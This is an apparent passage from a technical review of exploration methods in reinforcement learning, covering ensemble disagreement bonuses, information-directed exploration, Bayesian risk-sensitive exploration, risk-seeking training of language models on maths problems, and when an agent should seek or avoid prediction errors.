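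The noise does not cancel completely because it also affects what each network learns. If the networks had learned from separate plays of the slot machine with a constant learning rate of 0.1, their values would keep differing by about 2.3 points, which is more than they differ at the new door. Shared experience and a lower learning rate reduce this difference.

Flennerhag and colleagues measure disagreement about TD errors instead of values, because a network's estimate of an uncertain future can be consistently wrong. If the estimates for the current and next states are both 10 points too high on average, the average TD error is off by only 0.1 when γ = 0.99.

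They add βσ to the reward, where β sets the strength of the bonus. Only a separate group of exploration networks learns from this altered reward, so the original K networks still estimate ordinary return. At the start of each episode, the agent picks one network at random from the two groups and follows it throughout.

Flennerhag and colleagues' main small-scale test was Deep Sea, a grid of width N in which only one in 2ᴺ policies earns a positive reward. In a second version, a bad transition occurs with probability 1/N, and the agent cannot recover from it within the episode. Of the methods they tested, only theirs achieved near-optimal results in both versions. They could not get QXplore to perform well in either. Their method also relied on adding a fixed random function to each network to keep the networks from agreeing too early.

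In a much larger test on Atari games, the method raised the average score on seven hard exploration games by 30% over the baselines. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, it scored 5,233, compared with 2,061 for the underlying algorithm alone and a published 10,070 for RND. On *Gravitar*, the score fell from 15,680 to 13,000. The method was also sensitive to its settings on other games.

Flennerhag and colleagues point out that Gehring and Precup average errors over time, which measures the part of the error that learning cannot remove. Disagreement between networks measures the part that learning can remove, but rewarding it does not keep an agent from stepping off a cliff. If the networks disagree about an untried step over the edge, the bonus makes that step more attractive. If they all correctly predict that another action has a 5% chance of death, the bonus for that action is close to zero, and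 the risk deters the agent only by lowering the action's average value.

### Weighing lost reward against information

Nikolov, Kirschner and colleagues (2018), in *Information-Directed Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, estimated noise and ignorance separately and used both. They estimated the return of action a as its average value across several networks, μ(a), and measured ignorance as the standard deviation of those values, σ(a). Another part of the network learned the distribution of the return, whose variance gave the noise, ρ²(a). They divided this variance by its average over the available actions to reduce the effect of the reward scale.

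From these numbers, the agent calculates how much it could lose by choosing an action and how much it could learn:

regret(a) = maxᵦ[μ(b) + λσ(b)] − [μ(a) − λσ(a)]

information(a) = log(1 + σ²(a)/ρ²(a))

It picks the action with the lowest ratio of squared regret to information. With the three network values for each door from the previous example, λ = 0.1 as in the experiments, and correct noise estimates, the ratio is about 970 for the slot machine and 0.03 for the new door, so the agent opens the new door. Standing still gives no information, so its ratio is higher than either.

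Noise also matters when two actions are equally promising and equally unfamiliar. If both have σ = 1, an action with ρ² = 0.25 gives about 3.6 times as much information as one with ρ² = 1.75. The agent tries the less noisy action first, as Gehring and Precup's agent would, but without penalizing ignorance.

Nikolov and colleagues tested two versions on 55 Atari games. DQN-IDS treats the noise as constant, while C51-IDS estimates it for each action. The scores below are averages over the games, with random play at 0% and human performance at 100%.

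| Method | Ignorance guides exploration | Noise guides exploration | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped DQN | Yes | No | 553% | 139% |
| DQN-IDS | Yes | No | 757% | 187% |
| C51 | No | No | 721% | 178% |
| IQN | No | Yes | 1,048% | 218% |
| C51-IDS | Yes | Yes | 1,058% | 253% |

The comparison between DQN-IDS and C51-IDS is the most informative. Nikolov and colleagues kept the noise estimate from influencing the features that the rest of the network learned, so C51-IDS's gain over DQN-IDS should come from better exploration. The median score rose along with the mean, which a few games with very high scores can dominate. Each result for the two new methods averages only three runs.

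The estimated noise had to be kept at or above 0.25, because the agent could otherwise fixate on actions that seemed to have no noise. A very high weight on controllability has a similar effect.

The method avoids noisy actions because they teach the agent little, whether or not they are dangerous. A first step off a cliff may have a predictable outcome that the agent knows little about, which would make it very informative. With λ as low as 0.1, the regret formula adds little caution.

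### Beliefs about risk

Zaghw, Dayan and Antonov (2026), in *Weight a moment*, come closer to combining risk with ignorance. Their agent keeps a belief, expressed as a probability distribution, about averages that summarise the distribution of the return, including its mean, spread and shape. The belief narrows as data accumulates, but the spread of the return remains if the environment is noisy.

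To decide what to explore, they extend the value of perfect information, which the older Bayesian Q-learning applies to average returns. Suppose the best action found so far is worth 5, and the agent believes another action is worth 8 with probability 0.2 and 3 with probability 0.8. Learning the second action's true value would change the agent's choice only if that value were 8, for a gain of 3, so the information is worth 0.2 × 3 = 0.6.

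Zaghw and colleagues apply this calculation to objectives that include risk. One such objective would be the average return minus a penalty for variance. An agent with this objective could refuse a gamble it knows has high variance, yet try an action whose variance it doesn't know, if learning that variance might change its choice.

In simulations, their method learned return distributions more accurately than Bayesian Q-learning. It also achieved better control than a matched method that modelled the distribution of returns but not uncertainty about that distribution. These results support separating the two kinds of uncertainty, but better control does not necessarily mean fewer harmful actions during learning.

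### Risk-seeking in language models

Researchers have also used risk to widen exploration when training language models. Here "risk" means a preference about the spread of rewards, not physical danger. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, were concerned that ordinary training makes a model repeat the kinds of solution it already favours. The model's first answer to a maths problem becomes more accurate, but the chance that at least one of many answers is right may stall or fall.

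They replaced the average reward with

(1/β) log E[exp(βr)]

When β is close to zero, this score is close to the average reward, and as β grows, it rises towards the highest possible reward. Suppose one approach always earns 0.4, while another earns 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. Their average rewards are 0.4 and 0.1, but at β = 4 their scores are 0.40 and 0.46, so training favours the second approach.

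Jiang and colleagues first tested the method on a choice among 100 actions, starting with a policy concentrated around an action worth 0.6. Ordinary training stayed near that action, while training with β of 4 or more found the best action, worth 1. Very high values of β slowed learning. With five language models and six sets of maths problems, the method improved the chance of getting at least one correct answer in many attempts, while the accuracy of single attempts stayed the same or rose.

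The method changes the training objective, whereas Law, like Gehring and Precup, changed only how the agent explores. A failed attempt here is a wrong answer to a practice problem, so the model can try approaches that are unlikely to work with little harm.

### When to avoid errors and when to seek them

Whether an agent should try an uncertain action depends on how much damage a failure would do, even if the agent's knowledge stays the same. Suppose a robot earns 10 points per episode and has 1,000 episodes left. An untried action has a 5% chance of destroying it, a 5% chance of raising its return to 12 in every later episode, and otherwise no effect. The expected gain from trying the action is 0.05 × 2 × 1,000 = 100 points. If the robot is real and can't be replaced, the expected loss is 0.05 × 10 × 1,000 = 500 points. In a simulator, a crash loses only one episode, so the expected loss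 is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points. The robot should therefore try the action in the simulator but not in the real world.

Gehring and Precup's argument about recurring situations strengthens the case for waiting. If the robot puts off the action for 100 episodes, it gives up only 10 points of expected gain, a small loss if it can use the time to learn which actions are likely to destroy it.

Avoiding prediction errors is much harder to justify when rewards are sparse and failures are harmless. In SparseHalfCheetah, an agent can make few errors by staying near its starting point, but it earns nothing there, and a cautious agent has no reason to travel the 5 units to the reward. Seeking errors is reasonable in this task as long as the rewards are not too noisy or the agent can discount the noise.

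In LocalMaxEscape, the agent had to cross a region of penalties to reach the large reward, and its attraction to unexpected losses helped it do so. The same attraction could lead a real robot into a region where the first step destroys it. Before the first visit, the agent cannot tell from the TD error or the disagreement between networks whether a region can be crossed or will destroy it. A designer who wants to use an error-seeking agent on real equipment therefore has to supply that knowledge separately, for example through the constraints used in safe exploration.
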